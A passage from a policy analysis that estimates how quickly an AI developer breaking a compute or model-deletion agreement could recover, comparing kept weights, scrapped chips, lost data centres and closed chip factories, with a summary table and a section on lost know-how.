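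Growth in hardware also makes older models faster to replace. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one site had enough computing power for more than 20 such runs a month. A leader that kept such a site could retrain a model of GPT-4's size in a day or two if it could use the whole site for one run. Deleting old models as well as new ones would therefore add little to the leader's recovery time.

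### Getting the chips back

The second leader still has its model weights but almost no hardware to run them on. Its recovery depends mainly on whether anyone else still has chips and can make more.

*Other owners still have chips.* If the agreement binds only the leader, the leader can rent chips from them. At the prices Infobae uses, 10,000 processors would cost $600,000 to $840,000 a day. At the rate measured on the H200, those processors could run about 33,000 agents as soon as the owners handed over the machines. A government could also seize foreign-owned data centres on its own soil. Chips the leader bought would need installing. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the completion of a data centre's roof and its first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. A leader that had emptied its buildings but kept their power and cooling would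 probably need less time. An agreement that covered every country's large clusters would make it much harder to get chips from other owners, because the sellers would be breaking it too.

*The leader gives up its chips, but the factories keep running.* If manufacturers ship about 600,000 H100-equivalents a week, they ship a million in under two weeks. A leader that secured a tenth of that output would need about four months to get a million, plus the wait for the first deliveries, since an advanced processor spends roughly three months in the plant before packaging and testing.

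Data centres take longer to replace than chips. The large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. The low end is xAI's projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis. A gigawatt supplies about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the 1.1 kilowatts each that OpenAI's fleet needed in 2025. So a leader that had demolished its data centres along with its chips would need one to 3.6 years to recover most of its stock, while one that had only emptied them might need less than a year. A rival that wanted a long warning would therefore ask the leader to give up the buildings and their grid connections as well. Rivals could also watch for new construction by satellite and press the chip factories to stop deliveries.

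These speeds apply to American companies that can buy from TSMC. China would recover more slowly on its own. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents based on the July figure for Colossus 2. Fithian says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. If China scrapped its roughly two million H100-equivalents and foreign suppliers refused to replace them, it might need many years to recover. The United States is in a stronger position but would still need Taiwan's cooperation.

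*The factories are gone too.* Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more. They give no calculation, but the complexity of chipmaking makes the estimate plausible. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as saying that making a chip can involve more than a thousand steps and sometimes as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it must be extremely pure and takes the chipmaker a long time to approve. A plant missing one machine can't make the chip either, and a machine can depend on a single supplier, as ASML's lithography machines depend on one German company for their mirrors.

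A country that had lost both its chip plants and the companies that make the machines for them would have to rebuild both, largely one after the other. Two past projects give a sense of the time involved. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though all its suppliers were in business and it had built such plants before. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, and TSMC first used the technology in mass production in 2019.

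The leader would not have to invent anything to rebuild its chip industry, so the second attempt should go faster than the first. Older lithography machines could also make weaker chips much sooner, and the leader would need far fewer than a million chips to benefit from a model it had kept. A decade is therefore a fair guess for rebuilding the whole industry but too long for a small supply of poorer chips. Shortcuts that avoid large plants look unlikely soon, according to *The Closing Window*. The bigger doubt is whether anyone would agree to close the factories, since they also make processors for phones and laptops.

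### What the kept model adds once chips return

A leader that keeps its weights can use them as soon as it has one machine, whereas a training run needs many chips for months before it produces anything. If the second leader regained 50,000 H100-equivalents a month, it could run about 165,000 agents after one month. A leader that had lost both assets and regained chips at the same rate would have to put all of them into training for six to eight months to accumulate the 83,000 to 125,000 chip-years it needs. That estimate assumes it could add new chips in the middle of a run, which Epoch AI thinks developers could do with engineering effort.

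The hidden copy would thus give a head start of six to eight months if training had not become cheaper. If the agreement had lasted three years and the computation needed had fallen threefold each year, the same training run would need 27 times less computation, and the head start would shrink to about six weeks. Restrictions on algorithm research would slow that fall, making a hidden copy more valuable to a cheat that had lost its chips. They would also lengthen the recovery of a leader that had honestly deleted its weights.

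The copy would also become outdated if only the leader had stopped training. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the leader's rivals would be training with 25 times as much computation after two years, and a copy of Astra would do little to help the leader catch up.

A model that the leader keeps might also help build its successor. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the evidence on automated AI research in August 2026 and distinguished software engineering (writing the code for experiments) from research taste (choosing which experiments are worth running). The evidence is stronger for software engineering. In a long-running Anthropic test, the company's models now do much better than people with the same time limit on a task that involves speeding up a model's training.

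On research taste, the review describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers, with five to seven days each. The gap is striking, but the comparison included only two people, and Anthropic ran the test on its own models. Such projects also suit a model better than most research does, because a score shows immediately whether an idea has worked.

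None of this establishes that AI progress as a whole has sped up. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. The review also cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But the review warns that even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, for example if good data ran short or skill at problems with checkable answers did not carry over to messier work.

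How much a kept model would help therefore depends on how much it would speed up research, which nobody has measured well. If the next model would normally take a year of research, an assistant that made the work 10 per cent faster would save about five weeks, and one that doubled the pace would save six months. A leader that had deleted its weights could still use the best open-weight model as its assistant, so keeping its own model would help only to the extent that it sped up research more than the open one.

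Research also needs chips for experiments. While the second leader waited for hardware, its model could read papers, write code and suggest designs, but could test very few of them. Recovery would be faster if the model could do AI research without people, because each chip the leader regained would add research labor. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, so in an agreement signed around then, how recent the kept model was could matter a great deal.

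### The four combinations

The next table compares what a leader might still have when it breaks its word. It rests on these assumptions:

- The leader once had a million H100-equivalents and an Astra-sized model, and has recovered when it can again run such a model on most of that stock.
- It knows how to train the model and repeats the run on 250,000 H100-equivalents in four to six months, with no help from better algorithms.
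- If it scrapped its chips, it installs replacements in its old buildings in the first case, builds new data centres in the second and waits for a new chip industry in the third.

| What the leader still has | Chips for sale, old buildings kept | Factories running, data centres gone | Factories gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and weights | Days | Days | Days |
| Chips only | 4 to 6 months | 4 to 6 months | 4 to 6 months |
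| Weights only | Up to 5 months | 1 to 3.6 years | A decade or more |
| Neither | Up to 11 months | 1.3 to 4.1 years | A decade or more |

The first row describes a leader that only promised restraint. In the first column, scrapping chips delays recovery no longer than deleting weights does, and delays it less if the leader can rent a working data centre. Giving up compute causes a longer delay than deleting weights only once the data centres are gone too. That difference would grow as an agreement aged, because better algorithms would cut the recovery time in the "chips only" row from months to weeks or days but would not speed up construction.

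The figures for scrapped chips also assume that the leader needs most of its old stock back. For a smaller aim, such as running a few thousand agents, the recovery time in the "weights only" row would be much shorter, since the leader might rent or smuggle a thousand chips within weeks. The time in the "chips only" row would stay the same, because the leader would still have to train a model of that ability before it could run one agent.

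### Know-how

The table assumes that both leaders keep their engineers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "years of research" on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. A developer starting without that knowledge would need much longer than six months, even with the same chips.

Know-how does fade, however. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads. It had last made the material in the 1980s, had kept few records of the process, and had lost nearly all the staff who understood it. Relearning how to make it delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

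Like the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, chipmaking skills are easier to lose than the skills needed to train models. A training recipe consists largely of code, settings and logs, which a leader can store as easily as the weights. A chip plant depends on thousands of technicians who know how particular machines behave, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. If the plants closed for ten years, many of those people would retire or change trades. If the plants stayed open to make phone processors, the leader would keep the skills and most of the equipment needed to make AI chips again.
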